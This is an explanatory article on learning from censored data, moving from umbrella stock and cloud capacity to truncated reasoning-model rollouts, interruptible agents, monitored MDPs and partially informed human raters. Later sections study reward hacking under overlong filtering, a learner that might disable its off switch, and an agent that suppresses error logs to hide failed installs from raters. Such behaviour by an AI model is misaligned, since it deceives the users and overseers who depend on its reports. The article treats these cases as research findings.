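The manager could instead keep the sell-out days and count sales as demand. Her estimates would then fall more slowly, from 60 to 42 to 33, and reach about 13 after ten rounds.

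If each lost sale costs p and each leftover unit costs h, a shop does best to stock enough to cover demand on a share p/(h + p) of days, rather than aim for the average. When lost sales cost three times as much as leftovers, that share is 75% and the best stock is 75. But if the manager estimates the best level from sales records made at a stock of 60, she gets 60, because recorded sales never exceeded the stock. There is no spiral, but she never discovers the better level, and her costs stay 12% too high.

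*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes the "spiral-down" effect as well documented, but notes that a real inventory manager would override the resulting forecasts. The danger is greater when nobody checks them. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning* (2024) simulated lost sales on M5, a public retail dataset. A standard forecasting method spiraled down even though demand was fairly stable and the target was to have enough stock only 70% of the time. A version that treated sell-outs as censored values lost fewer sales but left more unsold stock.

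### When a forecast sets the limit

Cloud providers forecast how much computing power customers will need and reserve capacity accordingly. If customers need more, the provider may see only that demand exceeded the reserved capacity. In *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, Chen, Huang and Liu (2026) call this prediction-induced censoring, because each forecast determines what data is available for the next one.

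Chen, Huang and Liu prove that mixing the new records with older ones from a time when capacity was ample reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the new records get a share ρ of the weight, the estimate is too low by ρ times the bias above. In the umbrella example with equal weights, a manager who starts at the correct 50 gets 37.5 next, and her estimates eventually settle at 33.3 instead of continuing to fall.

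Filling in the missing values works only if the values are right. Using the limit of 60 underestimates demand on sell-out days, which averages 80. The sales records do not contain this average, so estimating it requires an assumption about demand above 60.

The system that Chen, Huang and Liu built makes such an assumption. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward for each decision. When capacity is sufficient, the reward is minus the actual cost of the unused part. After a shortage, nobody knows the actual cost, so the system uses a surrogate reward:

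reward = −c × (E[D | D > A] − A) × (1 + βn)

Here c is the cost of each unit of shortage, n is the number of consecutive shortages (up to a maximum) and β controls how fast the penalty grows. Expected demand comes from a bell-curve forecast. With a forecast mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a capacity of 60, expected demand after a shortage is about 73, so the estimated shortfall is 13. At a capacity of 70, the shortfall would be 10.5. Raising capacity always reduces the penalty for a shortage, and repeated shortages strengthen the incentive to raise it. The proof covers only the direction of this incentive and does not guarantee that the system settles at the best capacity.

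The researchers tested the system on three demand records from Alibaba's cloud by hiding any demand above the capacity the system chose. It had a lower average error than nine alternatives on all three records, and the lowest total cost on two. On the third, a version with a different forecasting model had a total cost of 4.3, compared with the system's 5.4. Removing the surrogate reward raised the average error by 55% to 115%. Removing only the extra penalty for repeated shortages raised it by 40% to 113%, so much of the benefit seems to come from that penalty rather than from the estimate of the shortfall.

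Two of the three records cover the same 23 hours, and only the last fifth was used for testing, so the results for those two records are based on less than five hours of demand. The forecasting model was also trained on true past demand, which a shop that has often sold out would not have.

### Which past stock levels are informative

Many shops choose an ordering rule from past sales and stick to it instead of adjusting their orders to learn about demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) explains that they often do this because frequent changes disrupt suppliers, deliveries and shelf space. Whether past sales can support a good rule depends on how much stock the shop had at the time.

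*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (Qin, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple example in which sales records cannot show how much to stock. Suppose a shop has always stocked 60 units a day and demand could be as high as 100. It will sell exactly 60 every day whether demand is always 60 or always 100. If each leftover unit and each lost sale costs 1, any method of choosing how much to stock will lose at least 20 a day on average in one of these two cases, however many records it has.

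The records do not have to show all of demand, though. They only have to extend beyond the best stock level. A past stock level a is high enough if

P(D < a) > p/(h + p)

This is the coverage condition for a single period. In the umbrella example, if lost sales and leftovers cost the same, the best stock is 50, so records made at a stock of 60 are sufficient. If lost sales cost three times as much, the best stock is 75, and the same records are not sufficient.

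The condition is stricter when the shop carries unsold stock into the next period. Monday's leftovers limit Tuesday's choices, so Tuesday's records must also reach the stock level that might be left over from Monday.

Records that meet the condition can be enough to identify the best decision but not its cost. Suppose a shop that always stocked 50 units sold nothing on three-quarters of days and sold out on the rest. Demand on the sell-out days could have been 75 or 100. If each unsold unit and each missed sale costs 1, the best stock is zero either way, but the average daily cost of stocking zero is 18.75 if demand was 75 and 25 if it was 100. The shop cannot determine which is correct from these records, however many it collects.

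Qin and colleagues also work out how many records a shop needs when only some of them reach the required level. Let r be the share that do, T the number of periods in the plan and ε the extra total cost the shop will accept. With unit costs and maximum demand scaled to 1, the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

T³/(rε²)

If only one record in ten is usable, the shop needs ten times as many records as it would if all were usable. Halving the acceptable extra cost, ε, requires four times as many records, and doubling the length of the plan, T, requires eight times as many. The number of records grows with the cube of T partly because ε covers the whole plan. If the acceptable extra cost per period is fixed instead, the number grows only in proportion to T.

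Ignoring past stock levels can be very expensive. In an artificial example with 20 periods, only one record in eight came from a day with enough stock. Treating all sales as demand led to 5.36 times the lowest possible cost, whether there were 64 records per period or 4,096. Using only the records from days with enough stock led to costs that were on average 6.5% above the lowest possible with 64 records per period and 0.15% above it with 4,096.

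Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, measure coverage at each stock level separately. Let N(t, j) be the number of past records for period t with stock above j, and let P(t, j) be the probability that the best rule would stock above j in that period. They define an effective sample size N*:

1/N* = average of P(t, j)/N(t, j) over all periods and stock levels

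The extra cost of the rule learned from the data is then at most about MT/√N*, where M is the maximum demand. This leaves out unit costs, logarithmic factors and a term that matters only in small samples.

For example, suppose a shop has 1,000 records for a single period and the best stock is 75. It stocked 60 on 900 of those days and 80 on the other 100. By this measure, its data is worth about 357 days on which it saw all of demand. Had it stocked 60 every day, the data would be worth only about five such days, and a million more records at 60 would not help. (The formula counts a level with no records as if it had one.)

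Their method for fixed data cautiously assumes that demand is somewhat lower than the records suggest, especially at levels with few records, so it stocks less and stays within the range the data covers. For a shop that has always stocked too little, this avoids reckless orders but does nothing to improve the next set of records.

Both analyses assume that past stock levels did not depend on unrecorded information about the day's demand. Suppose half of days are quiet, with demand spread evenly from 0 to 50, and half are busy, with demand spread evenly from 50 to 100. A manager forecasts which kind of day is coming and stocks 40 on quiet days and 100 on busy ones, but does not record the forecast. All the records with high stock then come from busy days. A learner using only those records would estimate that covering demand on 75% of days takes a stock of 87.5, when the correct figure is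 75. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) proves that hidden forecasts like this can leave a loss that remains however many records are collected.

### Stocking high in order to learn

A shop can also collect better data. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) concluded that a shop that sees only its sales has to do some experimenting. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that very little may be enough. They calculated the largest average excess cost that any demand pattern could cause for a shop using Kaplan–Meier, a standard method for censored values. When past stock was always too low, this worst-case cost stopped falling after a few tens of records. With 50 records, replacing one with a record from a day of full stock reduced the cost by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%.

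Han and colleagues designed a method that starts with high stock and lowers it as records accumulate. With high probability, the stock never falls below the best level, so the records from each round cover the levels that later rounds need. Over K rounds, the total excess cost grows roughly as MT√K. A shop that always saw full demand could not do better than this rate, so apart from logarithmic factors and start-up costs, censoring adds nothing to the long-run cost.

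### Waiting for a server to recover

When a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud stops responding, a program decides how many minutes to wait, from one to ten, before rebooting it. A reboot takes about ten minutes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the machine is likely to recover soon. If the program never waits more than three minutes, its logs don't record whether a machine it rebooted would have recovered in the fourth. A ten-minute wait also reveals the outcome of every shorter wait. *SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this asymmetry to evaluate and train new policies.

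Data from a policy with shorter waits could mislead Azure's engineers. The cost of a proposed policy, when estimated from that data, was 9% away from its true value, and adding more data did not reduce the error.

Sayer collects the missing data by waiting the full ten minutes on a random 10% of decisions. It then divides each observed outcome by the probability that the outcome would have been visible. Suppose that half of 100 machines recover after two minutes and half after five. A policy waits ten minutes 10% of the time and three minutes otherwise. Engineers want to know the average downtime if it always waited six minutes. They see all 50 fast recoveries but on average only five of the slow ones, which gives an average of 2.3 minutes. Sayer gives each slow recovery a weight of ten because it had a 10% chance of being seen, which brings the average to the correct 3.5 minutes.

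Waiting the maximum time explores more efficiently than choosing a random wait. If a system explores on 10% of decisions and chooses randomly among ten waits, it might try a particular wait on only 1% of decisions, so some outcomes would need a weight of 100.

The researchers tested Sayer on 13,500 events from a period when Azure always waited ten minutes, so they knew the result of every possible wait. They trained each policy on early data, ran it on a later period with only the feedback its own waits would have revealed, and retrained it on that feedback. The table shows how much each retrained policy reduced downtime in a third period, compared with always waiting ten minutes.

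| Policy | Reduction in downtime |
|---|---|
| Retrained with full information | 15.5% |
| Sayer | 14.7% |
| Never retrained | 8.6% |
| Retrained with a model predicting the missing outcomes | 7.6% |
| Retrained with a standard survival model | 6.1% |

Retraining on biased data was worse than not retraining at all, even when a model filled in the missing data. Without such a model or any weighting, the retrained policy was almost as bad as always waiting ten minutes.

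Sayer requires that one decision does not affect the next, and that a machine's recovery does not depend on how long the program is set to wait. Both conditions are reasonable for Azure's machines, but in a shop, leftover stock would violate the first. The longest wait was Azure's original default, so using it to explore was acceptable. If the most informative action did much more harm, taking it on 10% of decisions might not be acceptable.

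### The price of randomly lost feedback

In the bandit problems that Guinet and colleagues study, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, randomly lost results slow learning but do not mislead it. If the result of action a arrives with probability pₐ, the problem behaves as if it had this many actions:

d_eff = Σ 1/pₐ

The learner's regret, its total loss compared with always choosing the best action, is then at most about σ√(d_eff × T) over T rounds, where σ measures the noise in the results. If each action's result is visible half the time, the bound is 41% higher than with full feedback. A single rarely visible action can raise it more. With ten actions, nine always visible and one visible 1% of the time, d_eff is 109 and the bound is 3.3 times as high as with full feedback.

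When actions have d numerical features that help predict their results, the bound becomes σ√(d × d_eff × T). Here, the learner may incur extra losses early on while it corrects for having ignored the censoring, then settle into steady but slower learning.

These results do not apply to the umbrella shop, where the missing data come from exactly the days with the highest demand. But the shop can observe more of the demand by stocking more umbrellas, while the bandit learner cannot make the outcome of a particular action more likely to arrive.

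## Training episodes that are cut short

A limit can also stop an attempt at a task before anyone knows whether it would have succeeded. This happens routinely when developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program checks each final result, and training reinforces the answers that scored well. Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *ReAPO*, describe the most popular version, which compares each answer with the rest of its group:

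advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating rollouts took from 70% to more than 90% of each training step's time, partly because every step has to wait for the longest answer. Developers therefore limit the length of an answer, often to between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. An answer that reaches the limit usually has no final result to check. Its full length is a censored value, and nobody knows whether the finished answer would have been correct.

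### Counting unfinished answers as failures or dropping them

Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones to the same problem. The short answers are correct 50% of the time. The long ones would be correct 80% of the time if they all finished, but the limit stops 60 of them. Of the 40 that finish, 32 are correct.

Unfinished answers usually receive a reward of 0. Long answers then appear to succeed only 32% of the time, so training favours short answers even though long ones are better. With these success rates, short answers rank above long ones whenever the limit cuts off more than 37.5% of the long answers.

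Developers can instead leave unfinished answers out of the training update, which they call overlong filtering. The remaining long answers are correct 80% of the time, so the comparison with short answers is accurate again. However, the model is now penalized for wrong answers but not for running over the limit. If the 50 wrong short answers had run past the limit, all the remaining short answers would be correct, even though the model had not solved the problem any more often.

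Under overlong filtering, training can reward the model for leaving failures unfinished. The lender described earlier also caused its own missing data, but it gained nothing from the gaps. Overlong filtering also differs from cases where a reward exists but the learner never sees it, because here the model's behaviour determines whether there is a result at all.

### What the unfinished answers might have been

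Dropping unfinished answers gives the right figure only if, among long answers, those that hit the limit would have been correct as often as those that finished. Statisticians must consider the same kind of assumption when patients leave a clinical trial early.

Without that assumption, the true success rate for long answers could be anything from 32% to 92%, because the training records contain 32 correct long answers, 8 wrong ones and 60 with no result. If the 60 unfinished answers were repeating the same sentence and would never have ended, 32% is correct and so is giving them a reward of 0. If half of them would have been correct, the true rate is 62% and both methods are wrong. Long answers are better than short ones if more than 18 of the 60 would have been correct.

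Comparing answers to the same problem removes the effect of some problems being harder than others, but not the effect of differences between attempts. For example, an attempt that goes wrong early may run longer than one that goes well because the model keeps trying to repair it. A developer could check for this by letting a random sample of unfinished answers continue under a higher limit. If the limit stops every answer to a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem under either method, because the rewards are all equal or all absent.

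### Experiments with overlong filtering

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed overlong filtering because a penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. They reported that filtering made training more stable and improved results on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. As a compromise, they also proposed a penalty that grows gradually with length within a set range, so that an answer slightly too long is penalized less than one far too long.

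He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found no such benefit. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of 8,000 tokens, which at first stopped about 40% of its answers. When unfinished answers count as failures, the average reward for a problem is a product:

average reward = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the answers that finish

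For the long answers in the example, this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Training can raise either factor. In the first 100 steps, the average reward rose mainly because many more answers finished, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Part of that fall may be a selection effect, because answers to harder problems would also have begun to finish.

He and colleagues then tried two kinds of filtering. In the first, unfinished answers had no effect on training. Finished answers became more accurate, as intended, but the share of answers that hit the limit rose steadily, and overall accuracy during training fell. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. In the second, unfinished answers still counted as zeros in the group's average but did not directly change the model, and the results were in between.

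When the researchers later allowed 32,000 tokens, enough for nearly all answers to finish, the models trained with and without filtering were equally accurate on the AIME. The one clear advantage of counting unfinished answers as failures was shorter output. In a related model, average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy. Answers grew longer and more accurate when the researchers raised the limit in later stages of training.

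Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested filtering at four successive token limits, also with a 7-billion-parameter model. At each stage, the versions with and without filtering started from the same model. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000.

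At 32,000 tokens, filtering hurt performance. The model trained with it scored 70.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 71.4% for the model trained without it. That gap could be due to chance, because a single score of this kind has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The gap was larger on a recent set of programming problems (45.1% compared with 48.0%), and it remained when both models could use 64,000 tokens.

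In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that can run Python code while it reasons. Early in the project, they tried filtering out answers that ran over the length limit, but this had no benefit and increased the share of answers that ran over. Many of these answers were repetitive, and the researchers suspect that the model kept repeating itself because running over carried no penalty. When they counted unfinished answers as failures, the share that ran over sometimes rose above 10% but soon came down again. They list filtering among several unsuccessful attempts and give no scores for it.

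*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, tested filtering on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Filtering helped substantially under a limit of 8,000 tokens and very little under a limit of 20,000. It also reduced the proportion of unfinished answers that repeated themselves endlessly. This does not necessarily contradict the Microsoft result, because that proportion can fall even if the total number of unfinished answers rises.

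*VL Norm* (2025) reports another negative result. Neither filtering nor the gradual penalty was effective in training a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. Filtering produced the longest answers, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, which left the model less room to explore.

### Why the results differ

The table arranges the main results by length limit.

| Limit (tokens) | Study | Answers before training | Effect of filtering |
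|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | About 30% run over | Clear benefit |
| 8,000 | *Tricks or Traps?* | Not reported | Clear benefit |
| 8,000 | He and colleagues | About 40% run over | No benefit when tested at 32,000 |
| 8,000 or 12,000 | Shang and colleagues | About 1,000 tokens on average | No benefit, more answers run over |
| 16,000 | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | – | Smaller benefit |
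| 20,000 | *Tricks or Traps?* | – | Little benefit |
| 24,000 | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | – | Almost none |
| 32,000 | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | – | Harm |

Most of this pattern makes sense if what matters is how the limit compares with the length a sound answer needs. A low limit cuts off a lot of good reasoning, so counting unfinished answers as failures wrongly penalizes many of them. A high limit mostly cuts off answers that would never have ended. *Tricks or Traps?* supports this directly, having examined the unfinished answers and found more endless repetition at a limit of 20,000 tokens than at 8,000. The Microsoft result also fits, even though its limit was low. That model's answers initially averaged about 1,000 tokens, so one that reached 8,000 had probably gone wrong.

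The Skywork result is harder to explain. The limit stopped even more answers than in the AceReason experiment, so filtering should have helped. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* points out that He and colleagues tested filtering only in their first stage, but the AceReason researchers saw a notable benefit in that same stage. He and colleagues suspect that filtering left too few answers in each update. The two projects also started from different models and used different training problems, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

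### Pausing answers, stopping them early and limiting retries

Developers can avoid choosing between penalties and filtering by pausing an answer at the limit and finishing it later. Gholipour and colleagues describe how the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, save unfinished answers and continue them in a later training step. This recovers the missing result, but training changes the model in the meantime, so different parts of an answer come from different versions of the model. The developers may therefore have to exclude the older parts from the update.

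Other methods deliberately stop an answer when it looks likely to fail. One of them, ESPO, monitors the model's token probabilities as it writes and treats a stopped answer as a failure. It reduced token generation by more than 20%, and its reported rate of stopping answers that would have succeeded was 2.7%. No other method of this kind in the survey has a reported rate. ESPO scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 42.4% for stopping the same share of answers at random, so most of its value comes from choosing the right answers to stop.

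A limit on the number of attempts also censors data. Dao and colleagues let a model try again after a wrong answer and train it to succeed in as few attempts as possible. They set a maximum because retries take a lot of computation, and they acknowledge that this biases the training signal. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time. The model would fail nine times on average before succeeding, but with a maximum of two attempts, the recorded average is only 1.7 failures. For an easier problem with a 50% success rate, the average falls only from 1 to 0.75. The recorded data therefore understate the difficulty of the hard problem much more than that of the easier one.

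### Limits of the task and limits of the training

Researchers ran into this problem in robotics and games before they trained reasoning models. They often restart a simulation after a fixed number of steps to give the learner more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argues that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task or is only used during training.

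Many learning methods keep an estimate V(s) of the total future reward from a situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the learner moves this estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × I × V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. I is 0 if the episode has really ended and 1 if it continues. As a correction, Pardo and colleagues propose keeping I at 1 when the episode stopped only because it reached the training time limit.

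If a simulated robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it walks and γ is 0.99, walking forever has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The simulation restarts after 1,000 steps. If the software treats the restart like a fall, the target for the last step is 1. With the correction, it is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Elapsed time cannot be determined from the robot's position, so without the correction the learner gets contradictory targets for the same situation and undervalues walking.

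If the limit is part of the task, as in a football match of fixed length, nothing after the end should count, so I should be 0. The learner then needs the remaining time as an input, because the best action with a minute left may be a poor choice at the start.

Pardo and colleagues tested the correction in a small grid world with two goals, one more rewarding than the other. Only the corrected learner always headed for the better goal, which is the right choice when there is no time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements in simulated walking and running. The improvements were greatest for two bodies that reached the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. A robot that falls over early never reaches the limit, so the correction does not affect it.

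The right reward for a reasoning model's unfinished answer likewise depends on the limit the model will have in use. If training and users both stop it at 8,000 tokens, an unfinished answer is a real failure and deserves a reward of 0. If users will allow 32,000, the lower limit applies only in training, and an answer it cuts off is not necessarily a failure. Gholipour and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms, explaining that training with a limit can give an unbiased signal for performance under that limit, but generally not for performance without it.

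A token limit used only in training can still be useful. In the AceReason experiments, a first training stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after a second stage with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model scored 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The researchers think the lower limit taught the model to reason more concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later.

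The correction for robots is hard to apply to reasoning models. It would replace the missing reward with an estimate of the chance that an unfinished answer would have succeeded. Some training methods produce such an estimate, but the group comparison described above does not. If every answer stops at 8,000 tokens, the learner also has no data on how answers continue past that point. This is less of a problem for robots, because a robot at step 1,000 looks much like one at step 500, and the learner has seen what happens after step 500.

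### When people interrupt

People can also cut an episode short. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to fetch more. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it back in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the job, it may come to prefer staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong also worried that a learner might try to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling its off switch.

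Whether interruptions distort learning depends on the method. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. They differ in how they value the next situation, s′:

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Q-learning: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a) for any action a

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 7 for sorting indoors. If it goes outside, it can get 10 for bringing in a box or 2 for returning without one. People order it back on half of its trips, and there are no other rewards and no discount. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, so it values going outside at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so it values going outside at 10, and the robot goes out.

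Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided the robot keeps exploring enough. Sarsa does not, but a small change fixes this: its target uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one people imposed. The training method for reasoning models resembles ordinary Sarsa in that it scores what happened in a rollout, including the effect of any limit.

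The protection applies only if the learner records an interruption as a change in its own actions. If a person carries the robot indoors and the robot records this as a result of going outside, Q-learning will also learn to avoid going out. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because people often have a good reason to interrupt. If rain damages the robot but the reward does not include the damage, Q-learning will keep sending it out in the rain, and someone will have to bring it back every time.

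## Hidden rewards and human raters who see only part of the work

An unfinished answer has no result to check. In many other tasks, every action has a result, but the learner does not always find out what it was. For example, a household robot that spills water while its owner is out has still done badly, but it receives no complaint to learn from.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally models such tasks by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

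A monitored Markov decision process combines two of these. The environment is the task itself. The monitor is whatever determines which rewards the learner sees, such as a sensor or the owner's presence. It has its own states (the owner is home or away), its own actions (calling the owner) and its own rewards (often a cost for each call). After each step, the learner sees the monitor's reward and either the environment's reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "not shown". Its goal is to maximise

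Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉ + rᵐ)

where rᵉ is the environment's reward at step t, rᵐ is the monitor's and γ is the discount. The sum includes rewards that the learner never sees, so spilling water in an empty house counts as much as spilling it in front of the owner.

### Treating a hidden reward as zero, or ignoring it

Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C, where the learner can turn monitoring of its rewards on or off at each move without penalty. A round trip between B and C gives rewards of −1 one way and +1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives −10 and +2, for a total of −8. If the software records a hidden reward as zero, the learner can turn monitoring off for the −10 and on for the +2. The trip to A then appears to give 2 and the trip to C only 1, so the learner keeps going to A.

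The researchers tested several ways of handling hidden rewards on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, stepping on a penalty cell gave −10, and monitoring subtracted 0.2 per step. When hidden rewards were treated as zero, the learner walked over penalty cells unmonitored and used monitoring only when it was about to collect the positive reward. It did this because the step onto the goal appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without, although the unmonitored step was actually worth 1.

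A learner that discarded every step with a hidden reward never updated its estimates for unmonitored steps, so it kept using monitoring, despite the penalty, all the way to the goal. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

One method found the best policy in every version. It keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that it eventually finds the best policy if the learner can keep returning to every combination of environment and monitor states, the learner sometimes sees the reward for every environment state and action, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

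Even when these three conditions hold, the method can learn the wrong average reward if rewards are missing not at random. Suppose an action brings +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the monitor shows every +1 but only half of the −1s. The running average settles at one third, although the true average is zero. The method therefore also requires that, for a given state and action, the chance of seeing a reward does not depend on its value.

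### Rewards that the learner can never see

Parisi and colleagues call a monitored process solvable if at least one policy is best in every version of the task that would look the same to the learner. If the monitor never shows the reward for one cell of a grid, the learner can't find out from experience whether that cell is worth +1 or −1. The best policy may cross the cell in the first case and avoid it in the second. Such a process is unsolvable, but the learner can still reach a visible reward elsewhere. If the monitor never shows any rewards, the process is "hopeless".

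Optimism, a common approach to exploration, can fail even when the process is solvable. An optimistic learner starts with a high estimate for every action and lowers it when the reward turns out to be smaller, so it gradually tries everything that might be good. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The learner can see what a coin is worth only if it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. If it collects the small coin without pushing the button, it sees no reward and has no reason to lower its estimate. Both coins still look equally good, the small one is closer, and pushing the button looks like a waste, so the learner keeps collecting the small coin forever.

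Their solution separates exploration from reward. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state and targets the least-tried combination. If the logarithm of the total number of steps, divided by the target's count, exceeds a threshold, the learner heads for the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To reach a target, it uses separate estimates of how quickly it can get there, which it can update at every step because they do not involve rewards.

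In tests on small grids with several kinds of monitor, this was the only one of six exploration methods to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Pure optimism worked best when the learner could see all rewards and actions had predictable effects. It failed when a monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. In the bandit problems described earlier, by contrast, randomly lost results only slowed learning. Here, the optimistic learner filled each gap with an estimate that started out wrong, and its choices kept it from collecting the rewards that would have corrected the estimate.

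For unsolvable cases, Parisi and colleagues had proposed assuming the worst about any reward the learner can never see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this. A learner that assumes the worst too early will never look at rewards it could have seen, so the algorithm spends some episodes seeking out rewards it has not yet seen. These episodes become rarer over time. In the rest, it gives every unseen reward the lowest possible value and follows the best policy under that assumption.

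Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the learner spends on policies noticeably worse than the best cautious one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the chance of seeing the reward that the monitor shows least often, leaving out rewards it never shows. If ρ is 5% instead of 100%, the limit is 20 times as high.

The algorithm beat the earlier exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In a separate test, some cells carried a penalty of −10 that the monitor never showed. The earlier method kept entering them because its random starting guesses about their value never changed, while the new one learned to stay away. That test suited a pessimistic algorithm because the hidden rewards were as bad as possible, and the algorithm would also have avoided those cells if they had held high rewards.

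### When a neural network fills the gaps

A table of averages is impractical for large tasks. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. They replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards, so what the robot learns about one plant also affects its predictions for similar ones.

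In one test, the monitor showed rewards only in the left half of the room. The task is formally unsolvable, because the robot's data cannot rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The network still predicted that watering them was good, and the robot did about equally well in both halves.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one brought an unseen penalty of −1. The network received different codes for cacti and ordinary plants, but the robot watered both about equally often. The rewards it could see supported the same extrapolation in both tests, but it was right only in the first.

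Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tried a cautious version. They trained 500 networks from different starting points, repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy according to whichever of the ten gave the worst result. When unfamiliar plants appeared in the unmonitored half, the cautious robot watered one kind of them about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, while watering familiar plants slightly more. This test also had cacti in the monitored half, so the networks had already learned that watering some plants is bad. The result therefore does not establish that caution would have spared the cacti in the earlier test.

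### Raters who see only a log

In a monitored process, the learner at least knows when a reward is missing. It can't tell when human raters have seen only part of the work, because they give a judgement anyway.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common form of post-training for chatbots. People compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then favours attempts that the reward model scores highly. A standard assumption is that a rater prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

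P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total values of the two attempts and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. With β equal to 1 and a difference of 2, the rater picks the better attempt 88% of the time. If raters see everything, unlimited comparisons identify the value of every attempt, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the best policy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some observations of an attempt, such as a log. She scores the log by averaging the values of all the attempts that could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Ordinary training treats these scores as the true values, so it produces the policy that gets the highest scores on average.

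Suppose an AI agent has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can then install a programming toolkit, which works half the time. Success brings the total reward to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation. If this hides a failure, the total is −5, because the user would rather know about the failure.

If the log contains nothing about the toolkit, either the agent hid a failure or it stopped after installing the driver. The rater gives each a probability of 50%, so she scores the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives an open failure. Installing openly has a true value and a believed value of 3.5. Installing with errors suppressed has a true value of 3 but a believed value of 4.5, so training favours it. Training would favour the open installation only if the rater thought such a log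 meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

In a second example, the agent can install a software library, again with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. By default, the log records only failures. The agent can instead produce a long log that also records success, but the user dislikes reading it, which reduces the value of success to 4. If the log has no entry for the library, the rater cannot tell whether the agent installed it or skipped it. The table compares a suspicious rater, who assumes a 10% chance that the library was installed when the log has no entry for it, with a trusting rater, who assumes a 90% chance.

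| Agent's choice | True value | Believed value, suspicious rater | Believed value, trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

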